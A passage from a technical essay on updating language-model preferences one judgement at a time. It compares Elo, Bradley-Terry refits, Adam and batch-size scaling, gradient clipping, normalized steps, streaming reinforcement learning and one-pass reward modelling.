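where $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The expected score $E_A$ is the Bradley-Terry probability in other units, with 400 rating points corresponding to odds of ten to one. The outcome $S_A$ plays the part of the judge's choice $t$, and $E_A$ that of the model's probability $q$. As Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, observe, Elo is stochastic gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss with a fixed step size. $K$ is the learning rate.

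*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that chess uses a $K$ of 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players. When two players have equal ratings, each has an expected score of one half, so with $K = 32$ the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. With $K = 4$, each rating changes by 2 points.

Two games are enough to show the effect of order. Players A and B both start at 1400, with $K = 32$. A wins the first game, so the ratings become 1416 and 1384. B then wins the second as a slight underdog, gains 17.5 points, and finishes 2.9 points ahead. If B had won first and A second, A would be ahead by the same margin. If a league held the ratings fixed for both games and then applied both results, the players would finish level. At $K = 4$, the later winner's advantage is only 0.05 points. Cutting $K$ by a factor of 8 reduces the order effect by a factor of 64, as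 expected for a second-order term. Games between separate pairs of players don't interact, so their order makes no difference at any $K$.

A smaller $K$ also makes ratings steadier and slower to correct. Suppose two equally strong players only ever play each other. The gap between their ratings should be zero, but each result pushes it one way or the other. A linear approximation to the update rule gives the following figures:

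| Schedule | Typical error in the gap | Games needed to halve an error |
|---|---|---|
| $K = 32$ after every game | 76 points | 7 |
| $K = 4$ after every game | 26 points | 60 |
| $K = 32$ on the average of every eight games | 27 points | 57 |

Averaging eight games per update has nearly the same effect as dividing $K$ by eight. Both make a league's ratings steadier but slower to respond.

Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove a general version of the trade-off for any number of players, with a cap on the ratings. Their upper bound on the ratings' long-run variance and their guaranteed rate of recovery from a bad starting point are both proportional to the step size. They also show that the system can avoid this trade-off by still updating after every game but reporting each player's average rating over a long period. These averages come close to the true strengths. For well-connected schedules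 of matches, the guaranteed accuracy equals that of fitting all the games at once, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Their simulations also separate the time batching saves from the games it saves. They divided 40 players into two leagues of 20 and let several pairs play at once in each round. When each player had one possible opponent in the other league, parallel play needed far fewer rounds than playing one game at a time, but about the same number of games. When only one pair of players linked the leagues, parallel play took roughly as many rounds as playing one game at a time, and more than ten times as many games. The extra games within each league gave no information about how the leagues compared.

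### Why Chatbot Arena gave up online Elo

Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from two language models, began with online Elo and later dropped it. That change looks like strong evidence against updating after every judgement. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the operators' account, reports considerable variability in the early ratings. The team tried to find a $K$ that was stable enough but still let new models' ratings rise quickly. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces code from the project in which $K$ is 4, far below the values used in chess. The team eventually reshuffled the votes 1,000 times, ran Elo on each ordering and combined the results.

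Boubdir and colleagues studied the same problem in simulation. They generated the outcomes of 1,000 games between two models, then changed only their order. When the better model won at least 60% of the games, the ratings were stable. Near 50%, a single ordering could put the weaker model ahead, and higher values of $K$ made this much worse. Averaging over at least 100 orderings steadied the ratings.

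In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes, LMSYS replaced Elo with a Bradley-Terry fit to the entire history. The fit looks for the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable together:

$$\hat{R} = \arg\min_R \sum_{\text{votes}} -\log P_R(\text{winner beats loser})$$

Refitting is a different remedy from batching. A batched Elo system would process each group of votes only once, and its ratings would keep fluctuating, as in the last row of the table above. A refit goes over all the votes repeatedly until the ratings stop changing, so the result doesn't depend on $K$ or the order of the votes. The ratings are steadier because the oldest vote has as much influence as the newest. In preference training, the equivalent is to train a reward model to convergence on all the comparisons collected so far. A developer could do this after every new judgement if computing were cheap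 enough.

LMSYS also found that the refit produced mean ratings very similar to those from the online method, and almost the same rankings. The confidence intervals improved more clearly. The old ones were too wide because they measured the variability of individual online runs, although the team was publishing an average over 1,000 of them.

LMSYS gives two reasons why a refit suited its case: it had every vote on file, and most of the models it rated stayed the same from one vote to the next. The second condition failed for GPT-4, so LMSYS had to separate the votes it had been pooling for two versions, which turned out to have ratings of 1201 and 1152. Arena, in its later description of both methods, says that the online score never converges and calls this both a benefit and a drawback. Unlike the full fit, the online score adapts when the source of the votes changes. A policy in training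 changes by design, so a rating of the policy as a whole would go out of date. A reward model avoids part of this problem because it scores individual answers, and the quality of an answer about wool doesn't change when the policy that wrote it is updated.

### Adam and the size of a step

The equivalence between averaging and smaller steps holds for plain gradient descent, but Adam breaks it. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient:

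$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes the step almost independent of the gradient's scale, so multiplying the loss by ten barely changes the updates.

When a gradient is mostly noise, averaging $B$ comparisons shrinks its typical size by a factor of $\sqrt{B}$. Adam divides by a running estimate of that size, which cancels the shrinkage and makes the useful part of a batch step $\sqrt{B}$ times as large as that of a single step at the same learning rate. But there are $B$ single steps for each batch step, so together they move the weights $\sqrt{B}$ times as far. To match a batch step taken at learning rate $\eta$, the single steps need a rate of $\eta/\sqrt{B}$. For a batch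 of 64, that means dividing the rate by 8. Dividing it by 64, as under the linear rule, would move the policy only an eighth as far as the batch step.

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, tested this square-root rule on a variant of proximal policy optimization across 16 video games. They reduced the gradient batch and the feedback batch together, from 256 parallel copies of a game to one. With this adjustment and several others, the average normalised score at the end of training differed by only 0.052 between the largest and smallest batches. Without the change to Adam's learning rate, training became highly unstable at the smallest batches. Even one copy supplies a stretch of play, so the experiment did not test learning from single decisions.

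The square-root rule holds only when noise dominates the gradient. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *Batch size invariant Adam*, remove that condition by changing the optimizer. Standard Adam averages the gradients across a batch and then squares the result. Their version squares the gradient from each small part of the batch and then averages the squares, which keeps $v$ on the same scale at every batch size. They report that this works in a much wider range of situations than the square-root rule.

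With the common setting $\beta_2 = 0.95$, Adam also uses too few examples at a batch size of one to estimate how large the gradients usually are. Half of the weight in $v$ comes from the last 13 or 14 steps, which cover only 13 or 14 examples, compared with about 6,900 at a batch size of 512.

Adam can make a model overconfident when $v$ averages over too few judgements. Suppose, as an extreme case, that $m$ is not averaged and $v$ depends only on the current comparison. Adam then divides each gradient by its own size, so every judgement moves a weight by the same distance. If the model already matches the public's 70 to 30 preference for A, its large corrections after minority votes should balance its small corrections after majority votes. With equal steps, the seven majority votes in every ten outweigh the three minority votes, and the model moves further towards certainty about A. Averaging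 $v$ over more comparisons restores the difference between large and small corrections.

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, propose keeping the memory of $v$ constant in the amount of training data it covers. They measure it as a half-life, the number of tokens after which a gradient's contribution to $v$ has fallen by half. When the batch size changes from $B$ to $B^*$, the new setting is

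$$\beta_2^* = \beta_2^{\,B^*/B}$$

When the batch size drops from 512 to one, the rule raises $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to $0.95^{1/512} \approx 0.9999$. The half-life in steps rises from 13.5 to about 6,900, while the half-life in examples stays the same. Marek and colleagues found the rule by experiment and leave open why it works.

### Language models trained on one sequence at a time

The experiments behind this rule are the strongest evidence that a language model can train stably with a gradient batch of one. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 30 million active weights on 600 million tokens of web text, at batch sizes of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 sequences. For each batch size and each of four optimizers, they searched over the learning rate and the optimizer's other settings. All four optimizers reached their lowest loss at the smallest batch. Batch size one was also the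 least sensitive to Adam's settings, with nearly optimal loss across the whole range they tried.

Later experiments used larger models with much less tuning. On a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, Adam with a batch of one matched a tuned baseline with a batch of 512, and plain gradient descent did slightly worse. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, Adam with a batch of one beat the baseline, and plain gradient descent without momentum equalled it. Some of Adam's advantage on the larger model may come from the baseline's settings, which were standard published ones because tuning them would have taken too much compute.

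These results contradict earlier reports that small batches harm language-model training. In one such experiment, on a small model, batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. When Marek and colleagues repeated it and adjusted $\beta_2$ by the half-life rule, the difference disappeared. However, their best learning rates did not follow the scaling rules. Under the square-root rule, Adam's learning rate should increase 32-fold from a batch of one to a batch of 1,024, but the best rate rose only about threefold. A developer who moves to single updates can use the rules as a starting point but still has to search for the best learning rate.

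They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, for five passes over MATH, a dataset of mathematics problems. They compared a batch of 16 at $\beta_2 = 0.95$ with a batch of one at $\beta_2 = 0.997$, trying eight learning rates for each method. They conclude that Adam's batch can be as small as one if $\beta_2$ follows the rule. This removes the need to store accumulated gradients, and the memory saved can determine whether a large model fits.

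The paper therefore advises against gradient accumulation unless training runs on several devices that each hold a copy of the model. It generally recommends the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy, which could be a few thousand tokens on a single device. A comparison between two 200-token answers is smaller than that. In these experiments, batches of one and two reduced use of the processors' capacity by roughly 30 to 70%, and the paper doesn't recommend such small batches where the reduction is severe.

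Small steps can also be lost to rounding. The bfloat16 number format, which many systems use to save memory, stores only two to three significant digits. For a weight near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart. One update of 0.000064 would change the weight, but 64 updates of 0.000001 would each round back to the old value. Marek and colleagues recommend storing the weights at higher precision or rounding up or down at random, so that small changes are preserved on average.

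It is uncertain how far these results carry over to human comparisons. All the experiments used training data fixed in advance, whereas in single-judgement training each update changes the answers that the next person sees, so an error can affect the data as well as the weights. The loss was also ordinary next-token prediction, so a "batch of one" in the main experiments supplied about 500 to 2,000 targets instead of a single choice. Marek and colleagues suspect that small batches do well because language models stop training far from the minimum of their loss, where the signal is still strong compared with the noise. On questions that divide people, the signal in preference training may weaken much sooner. The experiments do show that a gradient batch of one is not unstable in itself, and that some of its reputation for instability comes from optimizer settings chosen for large batches.

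### Clipping each gradient or clipping the average

Training code often limits the length of the gradient before each step, a safeguard called gradient clipping. If the gradient $g$ is longer than a threshold $c$, the program shortens it to length $c$ and keeps its direction:

$$\mathrm{clip}(g) = g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Gradient clipping breaks the equivalence between averaging judgements and taking smaller steps, even for plain gradient descent. In batch training, the program normally clips the average gradient, but with single-judgement updates it clips each comparison's gradient separately. The average of the clipped gradients generally differs from the clipped average gradient.

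Clipping each gradient before averaging protects better against an outlier than clipping the average does. If 63 gradients of length 1 point the same way and one of length 100 is at a right angle to them, their average has a length of 0.98 in the common direction and 1.56 in the outlier's direction. Clipping this average to a threshold of 1 shrinks these components to 0.53 and 0.85, so the outlier still accounts for most of the step and the other 63 comparisons lose nearly half their effect. Clipping each gradient to the same threshold before averaging leaves 0.98 in the common direction and only 0.02 in the outlier's.

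On contested questions, though, clipping each gradient separately favours the majority. In the model that agrees with the public at 70 to 30, gradients have length 0.3 after a majority vote and 0.7 after a minority vote. A threshold of 0.3 doesn't change the majority's gradients but cuts the minority's by more than half. The two no longer cancel out, so the model moves towards A until it gives A a probability of about 87%. In a batch of 64 votes on this question, the average gradient is close to zero, so the same threshold almost never applies. Setting the threshold high enough to catch only extreme cases would limit the bias when clipping single gradients, but clipping would still treat a misread comparison and a sincere minority vote the same way.

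### Alternating good and bad answers

A short experiment from Princeton suggests that smaller, more frequent updates may sometimes be more stable than accumulated ones. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF*, a blog post by Shigida and Yu (2025), describes training a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4o wrote the preferred solutions, and the rejected ones had errors added on purpose. One run accumulated the gradients from both kinds of solution and took a single step that made the preferred solutions more probable and the rejected ones less probable. The other run took a step on the preferred solutions and then a separate step on the rejected ones.

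The accumulated run quickly diverged, while the alternating run did not. Shigida and Yu attribute the difference to the second-order term. When the two kinds of step alternate, each step's gradient depends on weights the other has just changed. They calculate that this favours weights at which raising the probability of good solutions and lowering that of bad ones move the weights in the same direction. They derived this effect for plain gradient descent but ran the experiment with a version of Adam.

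A simpler explanation is the difference in learning rates. Shigida and Yu meant to run the alternating steps at $\eta/\sqrt{2}$, or about $0.71\eta$, but used $0.5\eta$. They acknowledge the mistake and describe the post as unfinished. The alternating run's steps were about 29% smaller than planned, which could have been enough to prevent the divergence. Both runs also lowered the probability of the rejected solutions without the shrinking multiplier that restrains DPO, which makes divergence more likely.

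Neither run learned from single judgements, since each step combined several solutions. A DPO update on a single judgement would resemble the accumulated run in one respect, because it applies the gradients of both answers in the same step. To copy the alternating schedule, a developer would have to split each judgement into two policy updates, one for the answer the person chose and another for the one they rejected.

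## When a single step changes too much

The learning rate controls how far a step moves the weights, but the same movement can leave the probability of one answer almost unchanged and make another answer nearly certain. When an update uses a single judgement, that comparison supplies the whole step, so its effect depends on how strongly those two answers respond to the weights. In a batch of 64, each comparison supplies only a sixty-fourth of the step, which dilutes the effect of an unusually sensitive pair.

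### How far one step moves a preference

Let $m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the margin, the preferred answer's lead in DPO's implicit scores. In this notation the DPO gradient is $-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m$, so plain gradient descent changes the weights by $\eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m$. To first order, the margin then changes by the dot product of this movement with $\nabla m$:

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\|\nabla m\|^2$$

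Of these factors, the developer sets only $\eta$. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the model comes to agree with the judge, and $\|\nabla m\|^2$, which measures how sensitive the margin is to changes in the weights, differs from pair to pair.

In an invented example, the policy is undecided on two comparisons, so $m = 0$ and $\sigma(-m) = 0.5$, and the learning rate is 0.0001. If the squared gradient norm is 500 for the first comparison, one step raises the margin by 0.025, and the modelled chance that a judge prefers the chosen answer goes from 50% to about 51%. If the squared norm is 50,000 for the second, the margin rises by 2.5 and the chance goes from 50% to 92%.

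A single judgement can't justify a probability of 92%. In the agreement studies described earlier, two judges agreed on 71 to 80% of comparisons, so one person's choice supports only roughly that much confidence about the next person's. If a second judge picks the other answer, the multiplier is 0.92 and the margin falls by 4.6, which leaves the first answer at 11%. A third judge who sides with the first brings it back to 91%. The model has gone from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other and back again, on a vote of two to one. On the less sensitive pair, the same three votes leave the first answer at about 51%.

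Elo ratings avoid this problem because every game has the same gradient norm, so for equally surprising results, $K$ alone determines how far the gap between two players' ratings moves. In Elo's units, the two steps above correspond to a $K$ of about 4 for the first pair and about 430 for the second, although the developer chose only one learning rate.

Length is one reason sensitivity can vary this much. An answer's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so its squared norm grows in proportion to the answer's length if the tokens' gradients are unrelated, and with the square of the length if they all point the same way. In the second case, answers ten times as long have a squared norm 100 times as large. The change can also look harmless when measured per token. With $\beta = 0.1$ and two 200-token answers, a margin of 2.5 is a change of only about 6% per token.

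A lower learning rate prevents the jump to 92% but slows learning on the other pair. At $\eta = 0.000001$ the sensitive margin moves by 0.025, while the insensitive one moves by 0.00025 and needs about 100 times as many judgements to move as far as before. Averaging over a batch shrinks both pairs' contributions by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 100. Gradient clipping would reduce the ratio to 10 if it shortened both gradients to the same length. It can't remove the difference, because it also limits movement in the weights rather than the margins. Adam's scaling depends mostly on past gradients, so it doesn't adjust to the current pair's sensitivity either.

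### Side effects on other answers

The same weights produce every answer the model gives, so a step on one comparison also changes the margins of others. For a second comparison with margin $m'$, the first-order change is

$$\Delta m' \approx \eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m' \cdot \nabla m$$

A model learns anything general because a step on one example also changes its answers to others. If the gradients for a wool jumper and a silk scarf point in similar directions, rejecting a hot wash for wool also makes the model less likely to recommend one for silk. When they point in opposing directions, the step undoes some of what the model had already learned correctly about silk.

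A step can move the margin of an unjudged pair more than that of the judged pair. Suppose the judged pair is the insensitive one, whose gradient has a squared norm of 500, and another pair's gradient has a squared norm of 50,000 and a cosine of 0.3 with the first. The dot product of the two gradients is then 1,500. The step moves the judged margin by 0.025 and the other margin by 0.075, three times as far.

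Ren and Sutherland developed a framework in 2024 for tracing such effects down to the probabilities of individual tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, reproduces its central formula:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

A model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible token and then converts the logits into probabilities. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example, so it specifies the correction to those logits. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much the logits for the two prompts depend on the same weights, and so how much of the correction carries over from $x$ to $x'$. $\mathcal{A}$ converts the resulting changes in logits into changes in log probabilities, accounting for the fact that the probabilities add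 up to one. The approximation ignores terms in $\eta^2$ and describes a single prediction. An answer contains hundreds of predictions, each depending on the ones before it, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the formula only to the first token.

The preferred answer is also at risk. As noted earlier, it can become less probable even as the margin widens, an effect called likelihood displacement. If $a$ and $b$ are the gradients of the preferred and the rejected answer's log probabilities, the two log probabilities change in proportion to $\|a\|^2 - a\cdot b$ and $a \cdot b - \|b\|^2$. Suppose that $a$ has length 10, $b$ has length 20, and the two answers share enough wording for a cosine of 0.8. The changes are then proportional to $-60$ and $-240$, so a step that multiplies the rejected answer's probability by 0.30 also multiplies the preferred answer's by 0.74. The comparison's loss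 has fallen, but the judge who picked the cold-water answer has made the policy less likely to give it. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the judgement contains no information about whether they are any good.

A smaller learning rate reduces this displacement per judgement but does not change its direction. Averaging over a batch does not change the direction by itself either, because the batch adds up the same cross-effects. It corrects them only if it also contains comparisons with opposing effects.

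A related problem, the squeezing effect, arises when training pushes down a token that already has very low probability. Suppose the rejected answer begins "Soak the jumper in boiling water", and after the word "in" the model gives "warm" a probability of 60%, "cold" 30%, "hot" 9.9% and "boiling" 0.1%. If we treat the logits as directly adjustable, a gradient step against "boiling" lowers its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. A step that lowers the logit of "boiling" by 2 raises "warm" by 1.2, "cold" by 0.6 and "hot" by 0.2. The new probabilities are 75% for "warm", 21% for "cold" and 4.5% for "hot". Because "boiling" had almost no probability to lose, nearly all of the increase in "warm", already the most likely word, came from "cold" and "hot", and "cold" lost nearly a third of its probability.

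At the first word where the two answers differ, the simultaneous push towards the preferred word cancels this effect. Later words in the rejected answer follow text that isn't in the preferred answer, so nothing cancels the effect there, and shared weights can carry the change into similar sentences. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images and text, finds that the squeezing effect occurs under DPO when the rejected answer is an "easy negative". The loss on such a comparison is already small, but the shrinking multiplier $\sigma(-m)$ often doesn't suppress the gradient from the rejected answer enough. The paper attributes the effect to this unregulated part of the gradient, not to preference training as such.

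Single-judgement updates have some protection against easy negatives because both answers come from the current policy, which would write "boiling" after those words only once in a thousand attempts. Comparisons from another source, or from an older version of the policy, can contain many such unlikely words. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) suggests another safeguard, a score for each token's influence that can identify harmful tokens before the optimizer takes a step. It proposes the score for group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several fresh answers to the same prompt, and derives it for a simplified network.

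### Setting the change in the answer

Engineers who build adaptive filters, such as those that cancel echoes on telephone lines, solved a simple version of the overshoot problem in the 1960s. Their filters learn from one sample at a time, and the input can be loud one moment and quiet the next. The normalized least mean squares rule, or NLMS, divides each step by the squared size of the input. If a linear filter with weights $w$ predicts $w \cdot x$ and the correct value is $v$, the update is

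$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\frac{(v - w\cdot x)}{\|x\|^2}\,x$$

The prediction for $x$ then moves by exactly $\eta\,(v - w \cdot x)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, each update removes a tenth of the error on that sample, however large the input is.

The same idea applies to a DPO step. If a program replaces the fixed learning rate with $\eta'/\|\nabla m\|^2$, the squared norm cancels and the margin moves by about $\eta'\,\sigma(-m)$. At $\eta' = 0.2$, both undecided pairs above move by 0.1 in margin, from 50% to 52.5%. This takes little extra computation when the gradient comes from one comparison, since the program has already computed the gradient and only has to measure its length. Training code normally computes only the combined gradient for a batch, so finding the lengths of the individual gradients takes extra work.

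Normalization also changes what the model learns from a collection of judgements. The sensitive pair now has a learning rate 100 times lower than the insensitive one. If long answers have larger gradients, judgements about them have less influence when they conflict with judgements about short answers. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that this reweighting can change the solution that training converges to, but they accept it because their software agents face targets that keep moving, so there is no fixed solution to converge to. People's preferences about stain removal change far more slowly, so a developer who wants the policy to match them has more reason to worry about the bias.

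On a single contested question, however, the method is fair to both sides, because $\nabla m$ has the same length whichever answer the judge picks. If the developer made every judgement move the margin by the same amount, the method would favour the majority, as Adam does when it adjusts its scale to the current comparison alone.

### The stream barrier

Most recent work on learning from one sample at a time comes from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to act by trial and error. Modern systems usually store past experience in a replay buffer and train on batches drawn from it. In streaming reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from each moment of experience as it arrives, then discards it. This approach often fails, a problem that *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood, 2024) calls the stream barrier.

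They trained agents to control simulated bodies, such as a walking humanoid and a dog, and to play Atari video games. When they cut the buffer and batch sizes of three standard algorithms to one, all three struggled on the harder tasks. A classic streaming method did worse, diverging on the simulated bodies even at a step size of $10^{-11}$. On MinAtar, a set of simplified games, neither the classic streaming method nor a standard algorithm with a batch of one failed. So a batch of one doesn't always cause failure in this setting either, but when it does, a low learning rate doesn't always prevent it.

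Part of the difficulty lies in how these agents learn. An agent keeps a value function $V(s)$, its prediction of the total future reward from situation $s$. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ and receiving a reward $r$, it compares the old prediction with a revised one:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below one, makes distant rewards count for less. Training moves $V(s)$ to reduce the error $\delta$, but the target contains $V(s')$, which comes from the same network and also changes. A bad update can therefore corrupt the targets for later updates. In preference training, by contrast, updating the weights does not change the judge's choice.

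Elsayed and colleagues say that an update overshoots if it reverses the sign of the error on the sample that produced it. To measure this, they use the effective step size, the fraction of the error that the update removes:

$$\xi = \frac{\delta - \delta_+}{\delta}$$

Here $\delta_+$ is the error after the update. A value of 0.5 means that the update has removed half the error, and a value above 1 means that it has overshot. A program can try a step, measure $\xi$, and shrink the step until $\xi$ is below a limit such as 0.05. Since every attempt requires running the network again, they replace this search with a formula that they call overshooting-bounded gradient descent, or ObGD:

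$$\alpha \leftarrow \min\!\left(\alpha,\; \frac{1}{\kappa\,\max(|\delta|,1)\,\|z\|_1}\right)$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\kappa$ is a safety factor of 2 or 3, and $z$ is a decaying sum of recent gradients, which lets a reward reinforce the actions that led up to it. $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$. Since the weights change by $\alpha\delta z$, the rule limits the total absolute change across all weights to $1/\kappa$. It also limits the effective step size if no entry in the gradient of the error exceeds 1. The researchers justify this assumption for situations that resemble each other.

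With ObGD and several other changes, streaming agents learned stably and often matched batch methods. The researchers ran each method 30 times for 20 million steps on the simulated bodies. The streaming agent beat proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm common in RLHF, on every task in their long-run comparison, and PPO got worse with continued training on all of them. The streaming agent also beat soft actor-critic, a strong method that relies on a replay buffer, on two dog tasks where soft actor-critic diverged before the end of training.

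Much of this recipe doesn't fit a language model. The networks started with most of their weights at zero to reduce interference between dissimilar inputs. A language model can't start that way because its weights already hold what it has learned. Successive moments for a robot are also very similar, so streaming gradients can push the network in one direction for a while and then in another. Comparisons from many users would vary more from one to the next.

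The sign test also fails, because a preference has no finite target to overshoot. If the judge picks A, the error is $1 - q$, which stays positive however close the probability $q$ gets to 1. The step that took the sensitive pair from 50% to 92% had an effective step size of 0.85, but the sign test wouldn't count it as an overshoot. The lower limit of 0.05 would still help, because it would stop the step once the probability reached 52.5%, a movement of 0.1 in the margin. The trial-and-error version may be practical for a single-judgement update, since a model can score two answers a few more times in much less time than a person needs to read them.

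### Intentional updates

Sharifnassab and colleagues extend the NLMS idea to deep networks. They first decide how much an update should change some output $y$ of the network, and then solve for the step size that would achieve it. For an intended change $\Delta$ and a direction of movement $d$, a first-order approximation gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\Delta}{\nabla y \cdot d}$$

For the value function, the intended change is a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the error $\delta$, so the step size becomes $\eta/\|\nabla V(s)\|^2$. For the policy, it is a change in the log probability of the action just taken. The size of that change depends on the action's advantage $A$, an estimate of how much better it turned out than expected:

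$$\Delta \log \pi(a \mid s) \approx \eta\,\frac{A}{\bar A}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta}{\bar A\,\|\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\|^2}$$

The running average $\bar A$ of the advantage's absolute value keeps the typical change near $\eta$, but an unusually large advantage still produces an unusually large change.

The researchers tested the method on the same kinds of simulated bodies and games, with a batch of one and no replay buffer. It averaged 5,513 on a four-legged "ant", against 4,898 for the 2024 streaming agent, and 6,227 on a humanoid, against 4,920. It also depended less on the other stabilizing techniques. Without reward scaling, which keeps rewards within a similar range, it still scored 5,423 on the ant, while the older agent fell to 558. They report that it closed most of the gap to replay-based training on several of the simulated bodies and was competitive with batch methods on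 the games. One update of soft actor-critic took more than 100 times as much computation as one of theirs. However, on one task, turning an object with a finger, many runs were unstable until the researchers reduced the intended change.

They also checked how accurate the first-order approximation was, using a simplified version of the method on three simulated bodies. In nearly all updates, the actual change in an action's log probability was between 94% and 103% of the intended change. For the value function, the range was 88% to 107%. Nobody seems to have published the same check for a language model, where the corresponding quantity is the log probability of a whole answer and a small error on each of 200 tokens could add up.

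Because the step size depends on the action taken, the method can also change the average direction of learning. Suppose an agent chooses the first of two equally good actions 90% of the time, and its estimate of the expected reward is slightly too low, so that both actions appear to have the same positive advantage. Under ordinary policy-gradient learning, frequent small pushes towards the first action cancel rare large pushes towards the second. The intentional rule makes every push change the log probability of the chosen action by the same amount. Because the first action's probability is already high, changing its log probability by that amount requires a far larger change in the weights. The pushes therefore no longer cancel, and the agent drifts towards the action it already favoured. Sharifnassab and colleagues acknowledge this bias and would prefer a step size that doesn't depend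 on the action, although the bias did not hinder learning in their experiments.

A normalized DPO step avoids this bias, because $\|\nabla m\|^2$ involves both answers and is the same whichever one wins. The bias could return if a developer tried to prevent likelihood displacement by controlling the preferred answer's log probability, because the step size would then depend on which answer the judge picked.

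The researchers admit another weakness. When the current gradient is small, the method takes a large step in the weights to achieve the intended change, which can cause large changes elsewhere. In the example above, a fixed learning rate moved the insensitive pair's margin by 0.025 and an unjudged pair's by 0.075. Normalization with $\eta' = 0.2$ takes a step four times as large, which moves the judged margin by 0.1 as intended and the unjudged one by 0.3. The researchers tried a safeguard against such effects, but it didn't improve results on their tasks. The weakness matters more for a language model than for a simulated ant with one task, because the language model uses the same weights to answer questions on many subjects.

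A test on simulated robots comes closer to fine-tuning, because the policies had already learned their task in large batches. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk to a goal, switched it to streaming updates, and then disabled a leg, changed the floor's friction or moved the goals. The policy kept working after the switch and then adapted, improving its success rate by up to 90% over the original policy. Stability depended heavily on the choice of optimizer. In object-handling tasks, performance declined over time and the robots recovered less well in the more complex settings.

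Those results suggest that a pretrained network, at least one with four layers of 256 units, can tolerate a long run of single-sample updates. Vitchutripop and colleagues deliberately did not examine whether the robots could still do what they had learned before. For a language model, that would be one of the first things to measure, since correcting an answer about wool isn't worthwhile if it makes the model worse at arithmetic.

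### One-pass reward modelling

A reward model allows a more complete solution, because a developer can restrict learning to its final layer. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, assume that a fixed network turns each answer into a list of $d$ features and that the answer's score is a weighted sum of them. Only the weights in this sum change. For the $n$-th comparison, let $z_n$ be the difference between the two answers' features, $q_n$ the model's probability that the first answer wins, and $t_n$ the outcome, 1 or 0. Their update is

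$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + \eta\,(t_n - q_n)\,\tilde H_n^{-1} z_n, \qquad \tilde H_n = H_n + \eta\,q_n(1-q_n)\,z_n z_n^\top$$

If a step takes the weights outside a permitted range, the algorithm moves them back to the nearest permitted point. The matrix $H_n$ starts as a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix, and the algorithm adds to it the curvature of the loss for each earlier comparison. It therefore measures how much evidence those comparisons provide about each direction in the space of features. Dividing by $H_n$ makes steps small in directions that many judgements have already covered and large in new directions.

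If judges answer the same question about wool repeatedly, later judgements change the model less. In the simplest case, with a single feature, $z = 1$, $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the first judgement moves the score gap by 0.4. By the hundredth, when the model gives the majority answer a probability near 70%, another vote for that answer moves the gap by about 0.014. The steps shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of judgements so far, so the estimate settles down, whereas an Elo rating with a fixed $K$ fluctuates indefinitely. A first judgement about tax returns, which involves different features, still gets a full-sized step.

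The matrix also limits side effects, which normalizing by the current gradient can't do. Suppose the model has been trained on 25 times as much evidence about a feature that matters for wool as about a feature specific to silk, and a new comparison about silk involves both equally. A plain gradient step that moves the silk comparison by 0.1 also moves a comparison that depends only on the wool feature by 0.05. The curvature-weighted step moves the wool comparison by only about 0.004, because it applies nearly the whole correction to the feature with less evidence. This protection covers only what people have already judged, so the model's responses to a prompt unlike any of the earlier ones can still change a lot.

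The usual alternative is to refit the reward model to the whole history after each new comparison, as Chatbot Arena does with its votes. The work per refit grows slightly faster than the number of comparisons, and the developer has to store them all. The one-pass update takes the same time and memory for the millionth comparison as for the first. However, it requires a full matrix, which has almost 17 million entries for 4,096 features and would be far too large to be practical for all the weights in a language model.

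Li, Qian and colleagues also prove that this economy costs little accuracy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the weights satisfies

$$\|\theta_n - \theta^*\|_{H_n} \le O\!\left(\sqrt{d}\,\big(\log(n/\delta)\big)^2\right)$$

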